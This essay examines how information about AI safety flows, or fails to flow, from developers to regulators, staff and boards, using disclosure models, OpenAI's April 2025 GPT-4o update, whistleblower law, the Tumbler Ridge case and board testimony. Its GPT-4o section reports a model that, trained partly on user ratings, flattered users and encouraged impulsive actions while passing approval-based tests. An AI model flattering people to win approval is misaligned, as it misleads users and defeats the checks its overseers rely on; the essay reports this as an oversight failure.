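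The example treats a test purely as a measurement, but developers also test so that they can repair faults. Suppose a developer that gets the bad result can spend 15 on repairs and raise the model's value from 20 to 60. If it tests under the duty, it would receive 80 half the time and 45 half the time, which averages 62.5, or 52.5 after paying for the test. This is more than the 50 it would expect without testing, so it would test. The duty therefore mainly discourages tests for faults that are expensive to fix. Lawsuits would discourage testing further, because if a bad result could later be used in court to prove that the company knew of the danger, even a free test might not be worth running.

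Less testing does not always harm society. Shavell distinguished information that helps someone use a product better from information that only changes its price. A test that yields only the latter costs money and just moves wealth between buyer and seller. Most safety tests do help users, since a hospital that knows about a flaw, for example, can protect itself.

If developers had a duty to test as well as to disclose, they could no longer use ignorance as an excuse, but they would still control the quality of the testing. A company that would rather not find a fault could have an unskilled tester run the required test for an afternoon. Regulators would then have the same difficulty as a manager who cannot see how hard an engineer looked for faults.

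### What an unverifiable report can convey

In the models of disclosure above, a company can hide the truth but cannot lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into models like these and models in which the receiver cannot check what the sender says. Crawford and Sobel (1982) pioneered the second kind in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They asked how much a better-informed sender can tell a receiver when both know that their aims differ somewhat.

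Suppose a developer knows how safe its new model is, again on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. A regulator decides how freely the company may deploy it, where 0 means no deployment and 1 means no restrictions. The regulator wants her choice to match the model's safety, and her loss is the square of the gap between them. The developer would like slightly more freedom than she would grant if she knew the truth. This difference, the developer's bias *b*, is 0.1 here.

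The regulator cannot rely on exact reports. If she believed them, a developer with a model at 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the freedom it wanted. If she subtracted 0.1 from each report, the developer would report 0.7.

A vague report can be honest. Let the developer say only whether safety is below or above some cut-off, *a*. The regulator then picks the middle of the range, which is *a*/2 for "below" and (1 + *a*)/2 for "above". For both messages to be believable, a developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between them, so its preferred choice, *a* + *b*, must lie halfway between the regulator's two responses:

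*a* + *b* = *a*/2 + 1/4, which gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. A developer at 0.3 would like a choice of 0.4, which is equally far from the two choices on offer, 0.15 and 0.65. A developer at 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it admits that its model is below the cut-off. No finer set of messages is believable at this bias. The cut-off falls to 0 at a bias of 0.25, and at that bias or any larger one the developer can convey nothing.

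Even two vague messages reduce the regulator's error. Without a report, she would always choose 0.5, and her average squared error would be about 0.083. With the two messages, it falls to about 0.031. "Below 0.3" covers a narrower range than "above 0.3", so she learns more from an admission that a model is unsafe than from an assurance that it is safe.

The developer also loses from its lack of credibility. Before it knows its results, its expected loss from the vague reports is about 0.041. If the regulator could verify the exact figure, she would always choose 0.1 less than the developer wanted, and the developer's loss would be only 0.01. A developer with a moderate bias therefore has a reason to invite verification in advance, though it may regret this if the results are bad.

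Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria in which the sender reveals only a range exist in a wider class of cases. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in that proof and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

The developer in this example sometimes admits to a low score because it wants a less safe model to have less freedom. A sender who wants the same thing whatever the truth is can convey no information. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are, and they all say they are good. Similarly, if a chief executive wants to release on schedule whatever the tests found, her reassurances give the board no information. An outside auditor can provide evidence the board would otherwise lack, as long as the auditor's pay doesn't give it a similar bias.

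### Repeated dealings, reputation and conviction

The models so far describe a single encounter, but developers deal with the same evaluators, regulators and customers for years. In *Relational Communication*, Kolotilin and Li (2019) studied a sender and a receiver who meet repeatedly and can voluntarily pay each other. They found that the two can always sustain full disclosure, though it may not be their best arrangement. If the receiver's decisions respond strongly to information, they may do better when the sender lumps extreme cases together, because the receiver is most tempted to break the arrangement in those cases. Since a developer cannot lawfully pay its regulator for a favourable decision, the result probably applies better to employment or to contracts with evaluators.

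Companies also reveal more bad news than the simpler models predict. Smith cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that models of voluntary disclosure could not explain how often managers forecast bad earnings. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, fear lawsuits over late news, or worry about the effect on sales.

Investors can check an earnings forecast against actual earnings soon afterwards, but a false safety claim may go undetected for years because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that hiding a fault saves a developer $10 million and exposure would cost it $200 million. A developer that cared only about money would hide the fault whenever it put the chance of exposure below 5%.

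Many safety staff presumably care about safety for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this, since its agents do some work without a bonus, but it suggests that these staff may do less safety work once the company starts to reward something else. Shared aims also make reports more precise. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a developer with a bias of 0.01 instead of 0.1 could credibly distinguish seven ranges of safety rather than two.

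Conviction can also produce a bias. An executive may sincerely believe that the world will be safer if her company stays ahead of less careful rivals. She would then want more freedom for its AI systems than a regulator would grant. In the model, the regulator would have to discount her reports just as if she were after money, because only the difference in aims matters.

### The 2019 argument about incentives

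In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked whether ordinary business incentives would be enough to make AI companies careful. They counted a system as responsibly developed if most people would find both its risks and the evidence about those risks acceptable. In most industries, companies have a financial reason to make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. Askell and colleagues argued that these pressures were weaker for AI companies.

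Customers were a weak check because they could not judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot directly evaluate aviation software. They could wait to see which products failed, but that would expose everyone to the failures. Products can also endanger people who did not buy them. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Similarly, a court that buys a biased program for assessing defendants may never suffer from the bias itself. Even a well-informed customer may not pay more to protect strangers, so a company may lose few sales by staying silent about risks to third parties.

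The threat of lawsuits was weak because the harm from AI could be too diffuse to blame on one company, or too large for a company and its insurers to pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer has $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion. A purely commercial developer would refuse to spend $2 billion to remove the risk, even though the spending would be well worth it for society.

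Very little regulation was aimed at AI in 2019. Askell and colleagues expected good rules to be hard to write, because regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, companies could move abroad, and slow rules might not keep up. They added that developers might misjudge the risks, since neural networks are hard to interpret. A company can therefore spend too little on safety without concealing anything.

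Competition could weaken all these incentives further. A company that cuts its safety work gains speed, and if being first to market is valuable, its rivals then have a reason to make the same cut. Askell and colleagues called this a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all were careful but each expects to gain by being less careful. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. The paper attributes this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which make them bear more of the cost of failures.

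Askell and colleagues thought that AI companies would find it easier to cooperate on safety under five conditions:

- They trust one another.
- They gain a lot from joint caution.
- A company loses little if its rivals do not match its caution.
- A company gains little by exploiting the caution of others.
- All of them lose heavily if everyone is careless.

The argument rested on theory and comparisons with other industries. Its authors assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first, while noting that companies that enter a market later often do better. They also treated companies as purely profit-seeking to examine a bad case, but they did not find this plausible and warned that treating companies this way could make it true.

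The paper's discussion of regulation is its most dated part, now that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to disclose some information. Its concern that outsiders are poorly informed has held up better. Seven years later, Bengio and colleagues still described developers as holding critical safety information that outsiders lacked.

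## What staff test for, and what happens to their warnings

Safety evidence usually begins with employees who choose a question and run a test. Their managers can influence that evidence long before a director or a regulator asks for it. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, sort the ways of doing so into four practices, drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries:

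- **Generation:** influencing which research gets done, and how.
- **Visibility:** controlling who sees the findings, inside and outside the company.
- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how far people trust the evidence.
- **Acknowledgment:** avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk.

A company can have innocent reasons for some of these practices. For example, it has to choose which research to fund. The practices become harmful when they prevent people from learning about a risk or managing it.

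### What companies choose to study

The tobacco industry is the best-known precedent for steering research. From 1954, American cigarette makers paid for studies through their own organization, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had used it to help sustain the claim that the link between smoking and disease was still unsettled.

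AI developers may similarly neglect harms that arise once a product is in use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help class 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability, and searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They divided the credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

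Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of the high-risk areas. Their safety research concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them before release. Six of their papers covered behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives, since a company that publicises harm from its own product may lose sales or attract regulation. But the figure for universities, which have no product to protect, was only 6%. Academics may neglect these areas because the companies hold the records of how people use the models. Strauss and colleagues also blame an interest in existential risk, which directs researchers towards catastrophes that a model might cause by acting on its own.

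The breakdown by subject supports the commercial explanation a little better. Overall, universities published about 2.3 papers for every corporate one. The ratio was about 6.6 to 1 for misinformation and 5.9 to 1 for medicine, but only 1.2 to 1 for accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. Customers notice wrong answers, so companies have a commercial reason to study them. These ratios rest on small numbers, including just eight corporate papers on misinformation, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. The study also counted only published work, so a gap could mean that nobody studied a question or that a company kept the result to itself.

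### Research that stays inside the company

Self-driving car companies provide a precedent for restricting who sees safety findings. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why AI companies leave safety work unpublished, describes a 2025 interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues. One interviewee called data "the new gold", and the study found that the car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

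The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival ones. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, though they think its move from pure research to building products probably contributed.

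Accounts differ on how freely OpenAI staff can publish research on risks. Calvin French-Owen, who used to work there, wrote in July 2025 that many people worked on practical dangers such as abuse and biological weapons, but that most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, met resistance when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks. All three could be right, since they worked on different subjects. One essay quotes a senior Anthropic researcher as saying that staff there were "generally very free to publish things" but had to weigh the effort.

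Much unpublished work probably stays that way because writing a good paper takes time, and a small engineering improvement may not seem worth the effort. Developers withhold some of the rest for security reasons. Some methods for making models safer can also make them more capable, which is another reason not to publish them. Researchers also worry that future models may learn bad behaviour from papers that describe it.

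The essay's author suspects that commercial motives also play a part, but admits that this is partly speculation. A company may want to be known as the only safe one, or to be the first to comply if the law gets stricter. It may have found a safeguard it considers too expensive to use, and if it published the method, people would ask why it hadn't used it. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. This last obstacle matters most for oversight, because a board or regulator needs to hear about unsolved problems more than solved ones.

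### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Decision-makers can receive evidence and still give it little weight. Drug companies have sometimes made favourable evidence look more independent than it was. Court documents released in 2009 showed that Wyeth, which sold hormone treatments for the menopause, had paid a firm to draft medical articles that appeared under the names of academics. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, it gave one kind of evidence much less weight than another, though there was no sign of deceit.

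After the update, the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main measure, which had limited flattery.

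OpenAI then ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions and habits with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but the company had no launch test for it.

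The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were reason enough to hold back the update. It launched because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, some 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

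The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this fault. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up ratings in such tests, and it had also used those ratings to train the model. If a model learns to win approval by flattering people, it will score well on a test that measures approval. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on the ratings. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over those impressions.

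OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the launch was decided by managers' preference for a measure that tracks growth, though managers responsible for growth have reason to prefer one. A company that cancelled a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy would also cancel many good ones. The testers' doubts reached the people who could stop the update, so launching it was largely an error of judgement, but OpenAI also failed to test for flattery.

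That gap may also be a case of the fourth practice, avoiding acknowledgment of a risk. Tobacco is again the famous precedent. In 1963, the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress that they believed it was not. OpenAI's case was much milder. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with people who set out to misuse a model, but a flattering model can harm a user who has no bad intentions. Strauss and colleagues found the same emphasis on malicious users in AI companies' statements about risk. This may be an honest choice of priorities, but it also spares a company from classifying something users like about its product as a danger.

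Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes affect how the company weighs its own evidence, but give outsiders no way to check. The public learned of the testers' doubts only because OpenAI chose to publish them, a week after the launch.

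### What an employee risks by speaking

A tester who fails to persuade her manager can take her doubts to more senior staff or to someone outside the company, and either can cost her money. Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares, which usually vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years. Suppose a researcher is due $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If the company dismisses her after one year, she loses $1.5 million. If she keeps her job but her warning lowers the share price by 10%, she loses $50,000 on the shares she already owns and $150,000 on those still to come.

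An employee's shares also give her a reason to prevent a disaster, which would lower their value much more than speaking out would. But the disaster may never happen, or may happen after she has sold them, while the loss from speaking out is immediate.

Her contract adds other risks. A confidentiality agreement can cover test results, and a non-disparagement clause forbids even criticism that reveals nothing secret. Few companies develop frontier models, so a reputation for disloyalty could also make similar work hard to find.

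A 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements made these pressures public. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that May that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. The company dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises.

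Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, staff could not have known that it wouldn't. Keeping the terms secret made them more effective, because outsiders who heard no criticism from former employees could not tell whether they were content or bound to silence. Outsiders in Dye's model have the same trouble interpreting a company's silence.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to prevent criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked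 companies to protect staff who went public after other channels had failed.

In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about repeated warnings that OpenAI had sacrificed safety for profit. Their letter included the complaint that the company had suppressed employees' ability to alert regulators and the public to emerging threats (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

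### Which disclosures have protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update their officers and directors on the reports every quarter.

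The act doesn't cover contractors or an engineer on another team who comes across a bad test result, and it doesn't protect anyone for talking to a journalist. A tester who reported that GPT-4o flattered vulnerable people would have struggled to show a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects more kinds of employees, but only when they report something they reasonably believe breaks the law.

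European protection covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public, if they had already reported the breach and nobody took appropriate action, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive's main gap is the one the "right to warn" signatories described, that people who report a dangerous practice are not protected if it breaches no rule. It is also less clear how much the directive helps someone working for an American company in San Francisco.

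The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close part of this gap in the United States. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law had been broken. It would also stop companies from making them waive this protection. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

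Companies also have their own policies on raising concerns. In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which offers staff an anonymous hotline and confirms that they may report to government agencies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month, Anthropic let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that discouraged people from raising safety concerns publicly. A company's policy can cover risks that the law does not, but the company can change the policy and often investigates complaints itself.

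### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

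About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The Next Web (2026) also attributes the decision to the company's leadership and adds that some of the employees recommended contacting the police. Fortune's (2026) summary of the Journal report instead implies that the employees made the decision themselves. All three accounts agree that staff considered a warning and that the company never sent one.

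By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting from families, survivors, the province and the school district. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

Complaints filed in September also alleged that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff, and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint alleges this "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved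 in the original decision. Kwon added that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations played no part, but his denial leaves open who made the final decision.

OpenAI's main defence is that the account did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Two weeks after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention a target, a weapon or a date, and that it would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria. Altman later apologised to the town.

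O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. If the criteria were in force by the time it happened, reviewing recently banned accounts again might have led to a warning in time. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer.

A lower threshold has drawbacks too. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers find 1,000 accounts disturbing in a year and that five of the users would go on to attack someone. Reporting every account would send the police to 995 people who would not have attacked anyone, some of them teenagers writing fiction. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) favours openness about how companies make these decisions over wider reporting to the police. But the police can learn things that OpenAI cannot, such as whether a user has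 access to guns, so OpenAI was applying its threshold with less information than the police could have gathered.

If the news reports are right, the reviewers' warning reached higher levels of the company, and whoever decided against a referral knew what the reviewers had found. The company did not share the evidence with anyone outside. Even if SB 53 had been in force, it would probably not have helped a reviewer who wanted to call the police herself, because a shooting by a lone user falls short of the act's catastrophic risks and the act does not protect reports to the Canadian police.

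OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, cited a California case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, arguing that ChatGPT had played a similar role for the shooter. The company's lawyers replied that neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They also claimed that the US constitution's free speech protections cover conversations with chatbots.

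Outsiders have struggled to obtain the evidence since the shooting. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

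OpenAI asked a California court to keep the full chat history sealed, arguing that its release could affect the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. Meanwhile, the company's lawyers have cited the same user's activity in its defence. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), they said that her use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The public cannot check these claims against the whole record while it stays sealed, though a judge can. On 17 December, the court is due to hear a request to open the records.

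### Employees who speak anyway

Some people speak out despite financial and legal pressure. Kokotajlo refused to sign his exit agreement even though he believed refusing would cost him most of his wealth. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to give their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. Fortune reported that less than two weeks later, former employees joined the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others in an open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that Tumbler Ridge exposed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. In 2026, staff also spoke out by resigning publicly and, in July, through the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

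These cases show that staff with something to lose sometimes speak out, but they are weaker evidence that warnings arrive in time to affect a decision. Many of the people named above spoke after leaving, when they no longer had a job to lose but could no longer see new test results. Employees can also criticise a company's general direction without revealing anything confidential, which is safer than disclosing that a particular model failed a particular test. News of the debate over the Tumbler Ridge account was a specific disclosure of that kind, and it reached the public only after the shooting.

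Nobody can count the employees who kept a warning to themselves, so the number who speak out does not measure how well the pressure to stay silent works. A better test would compare what staff report before and after a change in the rules. SB 53 may eventually make this comparison possible because it now requires large developers to keep their directors informed about anonymous reports, though the public does not see those reports.

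## What directors and trustees are told

A chief executive usually sets the board's agenda and decides which slides the directors see and which staff they meet, so the board learns most of what it knows about her work from her. Economists have modelled this dependence, and in 2026 Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced sworn accounts of how it worked at a frontier developer.

### Formal and real authority

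*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A board has formal authority over its chief executive because it can overrule or dismiss her. But if only she knows which option is best, she has real authority, because the directors will usually approve whatever she proposes, provided her aims are close enough to theirs for her choice to be better than doing nothing.

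In the model, the board and the chief executive both investigate before a decision. The board learns enough to choose for itself with probability *E*, and the chief executive does with probability *e*. If the board is informed, it makes its own choice. The chief executive's choice goes through when she is informed and the board is not, which has probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. With invented values of 0.1 for *E* and 0.9 for *e*, the board decides 10% of cases and the chief executive 81%. In the other 9%, neither knows enough to act.

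A board could raise *E* by investigating more, but the chief executive would then have less reason to investigate, because her findings count only when the board has none of its own. If *E* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance that anything she finds will decide the matter falls from 90% to 50%. For the same reason, a chief executive who expects the board to take over a safety decision may order fewer tests.

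In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue that a chief executive tells her board less when it monitors her more closely. The board both advises and supervises her, and it does both better when it knows more, but she wants only the advice.

Suppose a chief executive learns of a problem with a planned release. The board's advice would be worth 10 to her, but she loses 40 if the board uses the information to overrule her. She gains by telling the directors only if they are less than 25% likely to overrule her. A board that overrules her one time in five will therefore hear of every such problem and stop a fifth of the releases, while a board that would overrule her half the time will hear of no problems and stop no releases. Adams and Ferreira concluded that shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

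This result depends on the chief executive being the board's only source of information. If the evaluation staff or an outside evaluator report directly to the board, it loses much less by being strict. The result also depends on the board's advice being useful. If the directors know little about AI, their advice won't help the chief executive much, so she may keep bad news about a model from them even if they are friendly.

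AI systems could make the board's advice less valuable. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who has to judge an opportunity, such as a deal. She judges correctly if her knowledge is at least as great as the difficulty of the problem. Each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so she is right half the time. She can ask the board for help, but asking makes her look less able and raises the chance that the board will replace her. To persuade her to ask, the shareholders choose a board that will sometimes keep her even when a better candidate is available.

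If the chief executive can consult an AI system easily and in private, she asks the board for help less often. An AI that can solve any problem with a difficulty up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can solve a quarter of the problems that defeat her. The share is below half because those problems tend to be hard. When she asks the board less often, the shareholders respond by making it friendlier still. She becomes harder to dismiss but her pay falls, so she is no better off, and the company is worth less. AI that improves her own judgement can raise the company's value, but it also leads to a board that monitors less. Giving the directors AI reverses this only if it improves their abilities considerably more than hers.

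Ferreira and Li's model is purely theoretical, and its shareholders care about profit, not safety. But it predicts that boards will be weakest when executives have better access to AI models than outside directors do, which is presumably true of a frontier developer's strongest models.

### What OpenAI's directors learned in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's directors had unusually strong formal authority. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains, they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about this structure, but that it only worked if the company's leaders kept the directors informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

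McCauley was a witness in the case that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought in 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its charitable mission. A federal jury in Oakland heard the evidence in April and May 2026, some of it from recorded depositions.

Helen Toner, another former director, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quotes her as saying that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things". Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, similarly testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

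A board doesn't normally approve every product, and OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview. The directors might well have let the release go ahead if Altman had told them about it. But because they didn't know it was coming, they couldn't ask what testing the company had done. If checking the release was part of their job, this was an oversight failure by the definition used here.

Two other episodes from this period involve a safety board and two different models, and different people are said to have bypassed the review in each. Accounts of the trial can make them sound like one episode.

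In the earlier episode, in 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Warren and Trahan wrote that OpenAI's safety board had not yet approved the model, and that Microsoft denied the test until a former OpenAI employee reported it. The Indian news site Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, describes the board as a joint panel that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review systems before release. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

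McCauley heard about the Indian test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also reports that nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time, so it is unclear whether Altman knew about it when the board met. Either he withheld something the directors needed to know, or he didn't know because Microsoft had not passed the information on. In both cases, the board learned of the test too late to prevent it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian release among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

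In the later episode, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the company's safety board, according to her testimony. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. OpenAI announced that model on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman.

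Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer doesn't show that Altman released the model without a review, since Molo still had to prove that. Murati's testimony supports a narrower claim, that Altman gave a senior colleague false information about whether a review was necessary.

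If she is right, the information was false before it could reach the board. A director who had asked Murati whether the model needed a review might have received a false answer from someone who believed it. McCauley said of the directors more broadly, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board with such doubts learns little from a reassuring report, much like the regulator who cannot check a developer's claims.

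### Altman's answers and the verdict

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman denied being dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo listed accusations by former directors, Altman mostly said he was not aware of them or asked to see the specific testimony, Gold and Delouya report in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. He described his dismissal as an "incredible betrayal". OpenAI argued that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control, and was now trying to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

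Many of the witnesses had interests that could have affected their accounts. Murati runs a rival AI company. Zilis works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and has four children with him. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned, so they had a reason to defend their decision. But the witnesses testified under oath, and several people with different interests described the same habit of withholding information. Murati's account is especially useful because she said she had wanted Altman to stay.

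The law firm WilmerHale had already examined the dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers weighed the episodes that witnesses later described in court.

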